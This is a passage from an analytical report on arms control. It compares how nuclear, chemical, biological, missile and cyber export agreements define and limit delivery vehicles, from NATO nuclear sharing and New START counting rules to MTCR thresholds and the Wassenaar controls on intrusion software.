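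The *Treaty of Tlatelolco* also leaves out the carrier, but it bans the storage and deployment of anyone's nuclear weapons, so NATO's arrangement would plainly be illegal in Latin America. Leaving out the carrier therefore does not by itself explain the dispute over that arrangement. Latin American governments proposed Tlatelolco's wording on storage and deployment for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the superpowers settled on "transfer" and "control", which are vague enough for both sides to accept.

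Moscow tolerated the arrangement for decades, then began calling it a violation in 2014. In 2023 it started its own version when President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. He said Russia had already supplied Iskander missiles and helped adapt ten Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Under the American reading of 1967, supplying the missiles and adapting the aircraft were lawful as long as no warheads changed hands. Putin defended the stationing by pointing out that the United States had done the same for decades.

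The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty argued about nuclear sharing again at their 2026 review conference in New York. A draft paragraph noted the "ongoing discussion" of the practice and encouraged dialogue. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, several NATO members objected even to this, arguing that their arrangements predated the treaty and were consistent with it. Some wanted the document to credit nuclear sharing with discouraging allies from building their own bombs. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text, the third in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure largely to a quarrel between Iran and the United States, so nuclear sharing was at most a secondary cause.

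The practice may soon spread. In June the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, in *Bombák földje lehet Európa*, relayed a Financial Times report that the United States was willing to base nuclear-capable aircraft in more NATO countries. The talks were confidential, and no agreement was close.

### Banning a carrier because of its purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans both biological weapons and their carriers. Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

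The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has a more detailed definition. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention, sets out its three parts:

- toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose
- munitions and devices specifically designed to cause death or other harm by releasing those chemicals
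- equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with such munitions and devices

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and the munitions designed to deliver them, "together or separately", so an empty chemical shell is a chemical weapon. In 2013 Syria declared about 1,230 unfilled munitions, which it had to destroy along with its stocks of chemicals. The definition also covers a shell that keeps two ingredients apart until it is fired, even if neither is very poisonous alone.

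Lawyers call the test for biological agents and chemicals the general purpose criterion. It covers a substance based on what someone intends to do with it, and treats the type and quantity as evidence of that intention. Drafters chose it because dangerous substances also have peaceful uses. Water companies disinfect with chlorine, a choking gas that armies used in the First World War. Doctors treat muscle spasms with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. A patient needs only billionths of a gram, so a clinic would have no medical reason to hold a kilogram.

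The criterion also covers substances invented after it was written. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, mainly determine what governments must declare and inspectors must check. The Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was not on the schedules, but its purpose still made it a chemical weapon. The parties added Novichok agents to the schedules in 2019.

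Both conventions cover munitions and equipment based on what they were designed to do, rather than everything they could do. This is a version of the "specially designed" test. An ordinary artillery gun that can fire chemical shells is therefore not a chemical weapon, although the shells are.

### When a crop sprayer is a weapon

Suppose a farmer uses an aircraft fitted with a sprayer to treat 400 hectares three times a season, with half a litre of insecticide per hectare each time, and so needs 600 litres. Many insecticides can kill people, which makes them toxic chemicals under the convention. But because the purpose is agricultural and the amount is consistent with that purpose, neither the insecticide nor the sprayer is a weapon.

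If the farmer had 60,000 litres, enough for a hundred seasons, the quantity would no longer fit the stated purpose, and the farmer would need another explanation. A dealer who supplied a hundred such farms could lawfully hold the same stock. The sprayer's status would not change in either case.

Suppose someone borrows the aircraft and fills its tank with the nerve agent sarin to attack a town. The sarin is a chemical weapon from the moment anyone makes it for that purpose, and spraying it is a serious breach of the convention. On the usual reading, the sprayer is not a chemical weapon, because nobody designed it to kill people. A prosecutor wouldn't need the sprayer to count as one, but an inspector who found the aircraft before the sarin arrived would have nothing to report.

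The Biological Weapons Convention covers a farm sprayer once an engineer fits it with new nozzles in order to spread anthrax in an attack, even while the tank is empty. Farm sprayers generally produce droplets more than a tenth of a millimetre wide, which fall onto the plants. Germs do the most harm in droplets a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, which float and reach deep into the lungs, so the new nozzles produce a much finer mist. Iraq told UN inspectors that in 1988 it had adapted helicopter-mounted pesticide sprayers to spread bacteria. At the time, it had signed the convention but not ratified it.

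Even a sprayer that produces fine droplets may have a peaceful purpose. Public-health teams spray insecticide against mosquitoes in a much finer mist than farmers use, because the droplets have to stay in the air to hit flying insects. An inspector would have to look at other evidence, such as test records, who paid for the work, and whether the engineer had tried the sprayer with harmless bacteria.

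### Why negotiators chose differently

Negotiators of both the nuclear treaties and the biological and chemical ones wanted to leave ordinary aircraft and rockets alone. The nuclear treaties could omit carriers because a nuclear bomb has almost no other use and is very hard to make, so controlling the bomb and its materials was enough to make most carriers harmless. Governments could not ban germs and poisons outright, because these also have peaceful uses. They already had to judge by purpose which chemicals were weapons, so applying a similar test to shells and sprayers added little difficulty.

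Alliances also mattered, because NATO's defence plans in the 1960s relied on allied aircraft carrying American bombs, and the United States would not have accepted a treaty that ended this arrangement. No comparable arrangement hindered the later conventions on biological and chemical weapons. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States removed its chemical munitions from West Germany in 1990, before negotiators finished the chemical convention.

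Inspectors can check some of these definitions much more easily than others. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can count declared shells and watch their destruction. Intentions are harder to inspect, so its routine visits to industry concentrate on chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules and on larger plants. Each country has to enforce the rest of the general purpose criterion through its own laws and police.

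### Where the purpose test leaves gaps

Syria used a gap between the schedules and the broader definition. It handed over its declared stocks, but chlorine, which countries need for clean water, is not on the schedules. In 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The chlorine was a chemical weapon, but Syria never had to declare or destroy the helicopter, which was an ordinary military one.

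The biological convention has a wider gap because it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1975 but kept running a huge secret weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later described work on warheads to carry anthrax and smallpox on long-range missiles. The convention plainly banned such warheads, but no inspector had the right to look for them. Governments negotiated an inspection agreement until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets.

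A test based on purpose also depends on who decides which purposes are acceptable. The chemical convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. The gas killed more than 100 of the hostages, and Russia maintained that its use was lawful. In 2021 the convention's members voted, over Russia's opposition, that police may not spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

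## Agreements that limit missiles and other delivery vehicles

The chemical and biological conventions cover only those delivery vehicles designed for a banned weapon. To limit existing nuclear arsenals, American and Soviet negotiators instead regulated missiles, submarines and bombers, and mostly did not limit each side's stock of warheads.

Negotiators limited delivery vehicles mainly for practical reasons. A warhead for a long-range missile is about as tall as a person, and a country can store it in any guarded bunker. Silos, missile submarines and heavy bombers are large, take months or years to build and stay in service for decades, so other countries can count them by satellite.

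### Counting launchers

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) in June 1979. It allowed each side 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from January 1981. It counted launchers, which included silos, mobile launchers and submarine tubes, because a satellite can see a silo but not a spare missile in a warehouse. The treaty also banned systems for reloading silos quickly, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

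By then one missile could carry several warheads aimed at different targets, and satellite images could not show how many were under the nose cone. If a side had developed and tested a type of launcher for multiple-warhead missiles, SALT II counted every launcher of that type towards a lower cap, whatever it held. The cap for land-based launchers was 820, and no intercontinental missile could have more than ten warheads, so those launchers could still have held up to 8,200 warheads.

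The Senate never approved the SALT II treaty. President Jimmy Carter asked it to delay the vote in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would respect the treaty's limits anyway, but President Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

### Counting warheads by their carriers

The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. According to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, it also capped the total weight each side's missiles could throw at 3,600 tonnes. To count missile warheads, the sides multiplied the number of missiles of each type by the number of warheads agreed for that type. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that a launcher counted as holding a missile even after its crew had removed the missile. A country therefore couldn't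 lower its total by moving missiles into storage.

Bombers had a separate counting rule. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, although it could carry up to 20. A bomber equipped only for bombs and short-range missiles counted as one.

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* of 2010, usually called New START, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It counted the warheads actually on each missile, which inspectors could check at the bases, instead of the agreed number that each type of missile had previously been assigned. Each deployed nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

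The table compares the two treaties using the B-52 bomber, which can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, and the Minuteman III, a land-based missile that START counted as having three warheads.

| Force | Warheads carried | START count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 B-52s with 20 cruise missiles each | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each | 10 | 30, unless both sides had recorded a lower number | 10 |

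New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, so ten fully loaded bombers used up no more of the treaty's warhead limit than ten single-warhead missiles. The negotiators had some reason for this. Bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons, so counting the weapons actually on board would usually have given zero. Bombers also take hours to reach a target, and their commanders can call them back, which makes them less useful for a surprise attack.

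The count was still far below the real number of weapons. The United States has 76 B-52s, 30 of which carry only conventional weapons, according to Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*. Adding about 19 B-2s gives at most 65 nuclear bombers, which would have counted as 65 warheads. American bomber bases hold about 300 nuclear weapons, according to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimate cited in Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026).

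Christopher Ford, later an assistant secretary of state, criticised the bomber rule in New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* and argued that it was unclear whether the treaty would reduce deployed warheads at all. This is a fair reading of the text. The State Department's summary, *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*, put the new warhead limit 74% below START's, but the two treaties counted warheads differently.

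### A ban based on range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional explosives. A nuclear missile and a conventional one can look the same from outside, so banning both made cheating easier to detect. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. The treaty did not limit the number of warheads, and before destroying a missile, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear device and guidance system.

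The ban depended on the launcher as well as the range, so a Tomahawk cruise missile was legal on a ship but illegal on a truck. Each side could also test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. American officials said Russia exploited this with the 9M729 missile, first flying it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then testing it over shorter distances from a mobile one. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres.

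The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 2 August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2025). Sixteen days later it fired a Tomahawk from a ground launcher, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The treaty had kept such missiles out of Europe for almost three decades, but the United States could quickly make one again because its navy had never stopped using Tomahawks.

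### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. President Trump made no commitment and wanted a new treaty that included China.

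Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. The six months ended without a replacement for New START. A source told Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026) that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in further proposals.

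On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the statement also gave no timetable.

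New START limited the warheads on missiles without requiring either side to destroy those it removed. The Bulletin estimates that the United States has about 1,930 in reserve. Its 400 Minuteman IIIs carry one warhead each, and the Air Force says it is ready to add more if ordered. Putting three on every missile would add 800, though some missiles would first need new mountings. Il Giornale also reports that each of 14 submarines has four closed launch tubes. Reopening all 56 and filling them with Trident missiles carrying eight warheads each would add 448.

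An unarmed Minuteman III missile carried two re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads during descent, in a March 2026 test, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. Experts cited in Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* think Russia and the US could each deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. A limit on missiles and bombers would have stopped this growth only once they were all full. A limit on warheads would have applied sooner, but it relied on inspections that had ended six years earlier.

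### A threshold for exports

Unlike the treaties covered so far, which limited what two countries could own, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) limits what its members sell. The United States and six other countries set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its guidelines are voluntary, and each government decides on its own exports.

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) divides controlled items into two categories. Category I includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems. Early nuclear warheads were unlikely to weigh less than 500 kilograms. Category II includes other rockets and unmanned aircraft that can fly 300 kilometres, whatever their payload, and a long list of parts and materials.

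An exporter can't avoid the threshold by advertising a shorter range, because the same missile flies further with a lighter payload. For example, a hypothetical missile might have 3,000 kilograms of propellant and 1,000 kilograms of structure. Its final speed in metres per second is about 2,300 × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass), minus roughly 600 lost to gravity and air resistance. Over short distances, its range in metres is about that speed squared, divided by 9.8.

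| Payload | Full mass | Empty mass | Final speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 4,800 kg | 1,800 kg | 1,656 m/s | 280 km |
| 500 kg | 4,500 kg | 1,500 kg | 1,927 m/s | 380 km |
| 300 kg | 4,300 kg | 1,300 kg | 2,151 m/s | 470 km |

This missile is in Category I because it can carry 500 kilograms for 380 kilometres, even though a seller could truthfully describe it as carrying 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres. Under the annex, governments are to take this trade-off between payload and range into account. Iraq made such a trade-off in the 1980s, when it roughly doubled the 300-kilometre range of its Soviet Scud missiles by halving the warhead to about 500 kilograms and adding propellant. It then fired the modified missiles at Tehran.

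The annex also measures range with full tanks on the most efficient flight path, regardless of operational restrictions or the reach of data links. A drone that can fly 1,000 kilometres is classed as having that range even if its data link reaches only 200 kilometres.

MTCR members apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I items, whatever the buyer's purpose. The guidelines allow these exports only on rare occasions and with binding assurances from the buyer's government, and they prohibit exports of Category I production facilities entirely. Members have more freedom with Category II items, but the same presumption applies to any missile, listed or not, that they judge a buyer intends to use to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters also need permission to export unlisted items if their government has warned them that the items may be intended for delivering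 such weapons.

A system that contains a Category I item is itself Category I, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or copied. A rocket with a Category I engine that a buyer could take out is therefore Category I as a whole. The *Treaty of Tlatelolco* uses separability differently, excluding a carrier from its definition of a nuclear weapon if the carrier can be separated from the bomb.

### Rockets that launch satellites

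A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. The MTCR describes the technology of the two as "virtually identical", and its Category I includes space launchers above the threshold. Its guidelines are not meant to impede national space programmes, as long as those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Almost any large launcher could, so the exception is of little help to a country building one. In 1989 India tested its Agni missile with a first stage taken from a satellite launcher, which gave members good reason for caution.

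The American and Soviet treaties restricted space rockets less than the MTCR does. SALT II exempted space launch sites from its limits and banned their conversion into missile launchers. START covered a missile only if its owner had tested or deployed that type to deliver weapons. In January 1991, American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that Pegasus, an aircraft-launched rocket for small satellites, was outside the treaty for this reason, and the Soviet side accepted this. Each government already knew that the other had long-range missiles, so a few extra rockets made little difference. The MTCR is meant to stop countries from getting their first long-range missiles, and a satellite launcher may give such a country most of what it lacks.

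### Large drones

The MTCR has always covered drones but not piloted aircraft. This made sense in 1987, when most large unmanned aircraft were targets for gunnery practice or similar to cruise missiles. But large modern drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper take off from a runway, watch an area for hours and return. The Reaper can carry nearly 2,000 kilograms, which puts it well inside Category I, while a fighter that carries more is not on the list because it has a pilot.

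In July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would treat selected Category I drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk among them. The speed limit excluded faster cruise missiles such as the Tomahawk. Ford, by then in office, had helped develop the policy, and in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* he called the MTCR "gravely out of date" for many drones. President Biden kept the policy.

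On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review requests for large drones much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft. This removed the presumption of denial without changing the text of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the new reading would clear the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9 drones. An American official said the aim was to win the market back from Turkey and China.

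CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that even this was too modest, because allies' missiles and drones now help solve security problems. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that the former State Department official Vann Van Diepen warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could justify looser rules for conventionally armed missiles. His warning was reasonable, because those missiles are also now common in ordinary warfare. The risk from the drones themselves seems smaller. RAND studies from 2014 and 2018 played down the danger that buyers would turn them into cruise missiles, though slow drones could still spread chemical or biological agents.

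American rules for small drones have also loosened. Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* describes a Commerce Department rule, in effect since 13 August 2026, that raised one endurance limit from 30 minutes to three hours. The old limit had covered most drones on the commercial market. The rule kept the control on any drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

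### "Capable of" and "specially designed"

Missile rules use several phrases to connect an item to a weapon, and the choice of phrase can matter more than the numbers. The MTCR annex defines three of them for its own purposes:

- an item is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use
- an item is "designed or modified" for a missile if its properties make it fit for that job, even if it has other uses, such as a titanium-coated pump that could also handle corrosive liquids
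- an item is "capable of" a job if it is suitable as it stands, such as a military memory chip that would work in a guidance system

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, legally requires all countries to pass laws against private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction or their means of delivery. The European Leadership Network's *International Efforts to Control the Means of Delivering WMD* quotes its definition of means of delivery, which covers missiles, rockets and "other unmanned systems" that are capable of delivering such weapons and "specially designed for such use". This combines the broadest phrase in these agreements, "capable of", with the narrowest, "specially designed". If "specially designed" had the MTCR's strict meaning here, a missile that could also carry ordinary explosives would fall outside the definition. The resolution doesn't define the phrase,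 so governments can read it more broadly.

Resolution 1540's definition of means of delivery leaves out every aircraft with a pilot. The European Leadership Network attributes this to how widely such aircraft are used for conventional and non-military work. The exclusion is large, since every country suspected of having or seeking weapons of mass destruction also has aircraft that it could readily modify to deliver them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2023). A crop-dusting plane refitted to spread anthrax is banned under the Biological Weapons Convention, but it would count as a means of delivery under Resolution 1540 only if it flew without a pilot.

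The Security Council changed its wording on missiles once during the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Resolution 1929, adopted in 2010, decided that Iran "shall not" undertake any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". This covered Iran's larger missiles because of what they could carry, whatever Iran planned to put on them. In July 2015, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, Resolution 2231 replaced this with a paragraph that "called upon" Iran to avoid activity related to missiles "designed to be capable of" delivering nuclear weapons.

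The new sentence weakened the restriction by turning an order into a request and by making it depend on what the missile's designers had intended. Iran answered complaints about its tests by saying that it had no nuclear weapons and so had designed no missile to carry them. In 2016 the United States, Britain, France and Germany called Iranian launches "inconsistent with" the resolution, but not violations of it. Russia's ambassador said that nobody can legally violate a call. In 2019 the three European governments argued that one Iranian missile met the MTCR's Category I threshold and so was capable of delivering a nuclear weapon. This was good evidence under the 2010 wording, which covered any missile with that capability, but it didn't settle what the designers had intended.

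There is sometimes evidence of what a missile was designed to carry. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency described documents about work in 2002 and 2003 to fit a new round payload, which it thought could well be nuclear, into the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile. Such documents rarely reach inspectors, whereas foreign radars can measure how far a missile flies. The 2015 restriction lapsed in October 2023. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the earlier resolutions, which use the phrase "capable of". These took effect again in September, though Iran, Russia and China rejected the step.

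### Whether missile controls slowed anyone down

The clearest successes are programmes that governments gave up. Argentina cancelled the Condor II under American pressure, and South Africa ended its work on a space launcher in 1993 and joined the MTCR two years later. Both governments also had other reasons. Argentina needed American goodwill for its economy, and South Africa was ending apartheid and had already dismantled its nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service calls the MTCR's standards "widely regarded as effective", but that summarises expert opinion and is hard to test, because nobody knows what these countries would have built without the MTCR.

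India's experience is more mixed. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency and a Russian company over a sale of rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen. Russia then sold India finished engines but withheld the technology, and India did not successfully fly its own until January 2014. The delay mostly affected the space programme, because liquid hydrogen boils away and is poorly suited to missiles that must stand ready for years. India had already tested the Agni-V, a missile with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, in 2012.

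The main drawback of controlling a delivery vehicle's parts is that the controls also affect trade in those parts for other uses. According to the MTCR, most Category II equipment and materials have uses other than in missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Members can allow these exports, but the buyer has to wait for a licence, and a cautious official may refuse it.

Countries outside the regime can also supply each other. North Korea sold its Nodong missile or the missile's technology to Iran and Pakistan, where it became the Shahab-3 and the Ghauri. NTI lists all three as suppliers still outside the export control arrangements, and counts more than 30 countries with ballistic missiles. China is not a member either, though it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. According to press and expert reports, it exports Category I drones.

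Some non-members follow the guidelines, including Israel, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Center also suggests that India may have joined in 2016 partly to make its own long-range missiles look more legitimate. The controls probably made missiles slower and more expensive to acquire for countries that depended on Western suppliers. They did much less to stop governments that had a willing seller elsewhere, and almost nothing to stop those content to use aircraft.

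## Export controls on software that delivers hacking tools

Governments can measure a missile's range and payload. Hacking software has no comparable measurements, so when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control its export in 2013, they had to define it by what its makers designed it to do. The Arrangement is an export-control group founded in 1996 that now has 42 member countries, including the United States, Russia and most of the EU. Members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of items with both civilian and military uses, and each government then licenses exports under its own law.

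The 2013 additions followed the Arab Spring uprisings. Journalists had reported that Western companies sold surveillance tools to governments in the region accused of serious human rights abuses. According to Just Security, the negotiators wanted to restrict products such as FinFisher, spyware whose parent company marketed it to secret police. FinFisher lets an operator secretly monitor and sometimes control someone's phone or computer.

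### What the 2013 entries covered

The members first defined "intrusion software" as a program that meets two conditions. Its makers must have designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat a device's built-in protections. It must also extract or alter data, or change how another program runs so that the other program carries out outside instructions. The definition excludes some ordinary products, including debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and software that owners install to track lost devices.

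The members did not put intrusion software itself on the control list. They listed the things around it:

- systems, equipment and software specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- technology, meaning technical information, for developing intrusion software
- software and technology for making or using the listed systems

A company therefore needed no licence to export the program that runs on a victim's phone, but did need one for the server software that creates, installs and sends commands to that program. The members controlled the delivery system rather than the payload, the opposite of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers nuclear weapons but not the missiles that carry them.

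Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains, based on talks with people who drafted the control, why it covers delivery platforms and not the malicious software itself. Researchers and antivirus companies need to send each other samples of malicious software, often across borders, and controlling the samples would have hindered them. The platforms also take much more work to build than a single piece of attack code, so the drafters expected the control to affect mainly commercial surveillance companies.

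Access Now, a digital rights group, compared the entry with the documentation of existing products and concluded that the entry was narrowly tailored. It concluded the same about a second control from 2013, on systems that search the internet traffic of a whole city or country for information about individuals. That control applies only to products that have every feature on a list, and it caused little dispute.

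### The researchers' objections

Just Security doubted that anyone could separate a researcher's attack code from the tool that installs it. Code that installs spyware may look much like code that installs anything else, so it is hard to say when a programmer has "specially designed" it for intrusion. Privacy International noted that most countries had no definition of "specially designed" for most purposes.

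Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, argued that the definition of intrusion software described common programming techniques, not malicious ones. Their example was Detours, a Microsoft library that programmers use to monitor and repair running software. It met the definition and also counted as a tool for producing intrusion software. They added that researchers now exchange both samples and the tools that find flaws automatically, which the entries covered.

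One proposed alternative was to control software that secretly sends people's data out of a device or network without permission. This would fit spyware much better, but it would miss a tool built to destroy data instead of stealing it.

The entry on technology was probably the worst drafted. The members left attack code off the list so that researchers could share it, but listed the unpublished knowledge needed to write it. A researcher who explains a newly found flaw to the company that must fix it may have to pass on that knowledge.

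In May 2015 BIS, the US export-control agency, proposed rules to put the entries into American law. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, the draft published in the Federal Register, would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It explicitly covered penetration-testing products and treated proprietary research on vulnerabilities as technology. BIS would normally have refused a licence for any item that included or supported attacks on "zero-day" flaws, those unknown to the software's maker. It could also have required applicants to hand over source code.

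BIS received almost 300 comments. Learn Export Compliance describes one scenario that commenters raised, in which a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's product but must wait for a licence before warning the company. Under the deemed-export rule, a security team with foreign members might have needed licences to discuss its own work.

The EU adopted the same entries fairly quickly. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, found that the EU debate was about how much human rights should count in licensing decisions, not whether to have the controls. So the American problem probably came partly from how BIS proposed to apply the text. But the text was loose enough to allow that reading, and the United States went back to the other members to change it.

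### The 2017 revision and the American rule

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, helped the US government with the renegotiation, and the members published the result in December 2017. They changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", because many harmless programs might communicate with intrusion software but few direct it. They exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them) and for cyber incident response (exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack). They also excluded products that only deliver basic software updates.

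The exemptions for disclosure and incident response cover information, not testing tools. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) reports signs that some governments use the entries to regulate advanced testing tools and even attack code.

BIS issued its own version in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) added the entries to the American control list, together with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception lets companies send the listed items to most countries without applying for a licence, but BIS attached conditions:

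- it does not apply to embargoed countries
- it does not generally apply to government customers from a longer list of countries, which includes Israel
- private customers in the countries of most concern qualify only in some cases, for example if they are banks, hospitals or American subsidiaries, or if the export is for disclosure or incident response
- it does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's or operator's permission

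BIS estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new intrusion-software entries would qualify for the exception and about 50 would need a licence. A commenter called BIS's estimate of the paperwork costs, $2,520 a year for all exporters combined, a gross underestimate. That seems likely, because the figure covers filling in applications but not working out whether a licence is needed.

The rule took effect in March 2022, and BIS finished revising it that May. One company had complained that it would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before talking to them. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement because a listed government could otherwise get the tools through a contractor (Federal Register, 2022).

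### Three exports compared

Suppose an American security company makes three exports. It sends a foreign software vendor proof of a flaw in the vendor's product, including working attack code. It sells a general testing toolkit to a private company abroad. And it sells a foreign government a platform for planting and managing spyware on phones.

| Export | 2015 draft | Current American rule |
|---|---|---|
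| Proof of a flaw, sent to the vendor | Licence for unpublished technical information sent with the code | No licence |
| Testing toolkit, sold to a private company | Licence if it uses intrusion software | Depends on the toolkit, the customer and the country |
| Spyware platform, sold to a government | Licence, with refusal likely if it relies on unknown flaws | Licence |

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), the attack code in the first case, sometimes called a "payload", is not on the list. The accompanying explanation would be, but the disclosure exemption covers it because the vendor will use it to fix the flaw. The exemption would not apply if the company used the same information to train a foreign group for attacks.

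Whether the toolkit is on the list depends on what its makers designed it to do. The list leaves out scanners that find weaknesses without exploiting them and testing tools that make no attempt to avoid detection. It includes toolkits specially designed to launch and direct intrusion software, but the exception would usually let the company sell one to a private customer in a friendly country. If the makers had published the toolkit for anyone to download, the export rules would not apply to it at all.

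The drafters had products like the spyware platform in mind. The seller cannot use the licence exception for any government buyer, because it knows that the phones' owners will not have given permission. A court warrant might make the surveillance legal in the buyer's country, but it is not the owner's permission. If the platform encrypts its messages, American law puts it in an older category for encryption products. Until BIS added the same condition on use to that category in May 2022, a seller could have avoided the condition by adding encryption.

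The revision and the exception therefore removed most of the burden on researchers, but exporting the platform still requires a licence, which the government may grant or refuse.

### Effects on the spyware trade

Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, collected the best available figures. EU governments granted between 7 and 25 licences a year for intrusion-software systems from 2015 to 2021. In 2017 they granted 16 and refused 13, so the entry stopped some sales. But some of the licences may have been for advanced testing tools, and the figures do not show which customers the governments refused. Korzak also finds too little published licensing data to judge how well the controls work.

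Governments have also approved sales that the controls might have stopped. Bromley and Maletta cite a report that Greece admitted licensing the spyware company Intellexa to export its Predator software to Madagascar. These entries do not require a licence for sales between EU countries, although a European Parliament inquiry found in 2023 that some member governments had used spyware against political opponents. In 2021 the EU added a catch-all rule for unlisted surveillance tools that might be used for repression, but there are no reports that any government or company has used the rule.

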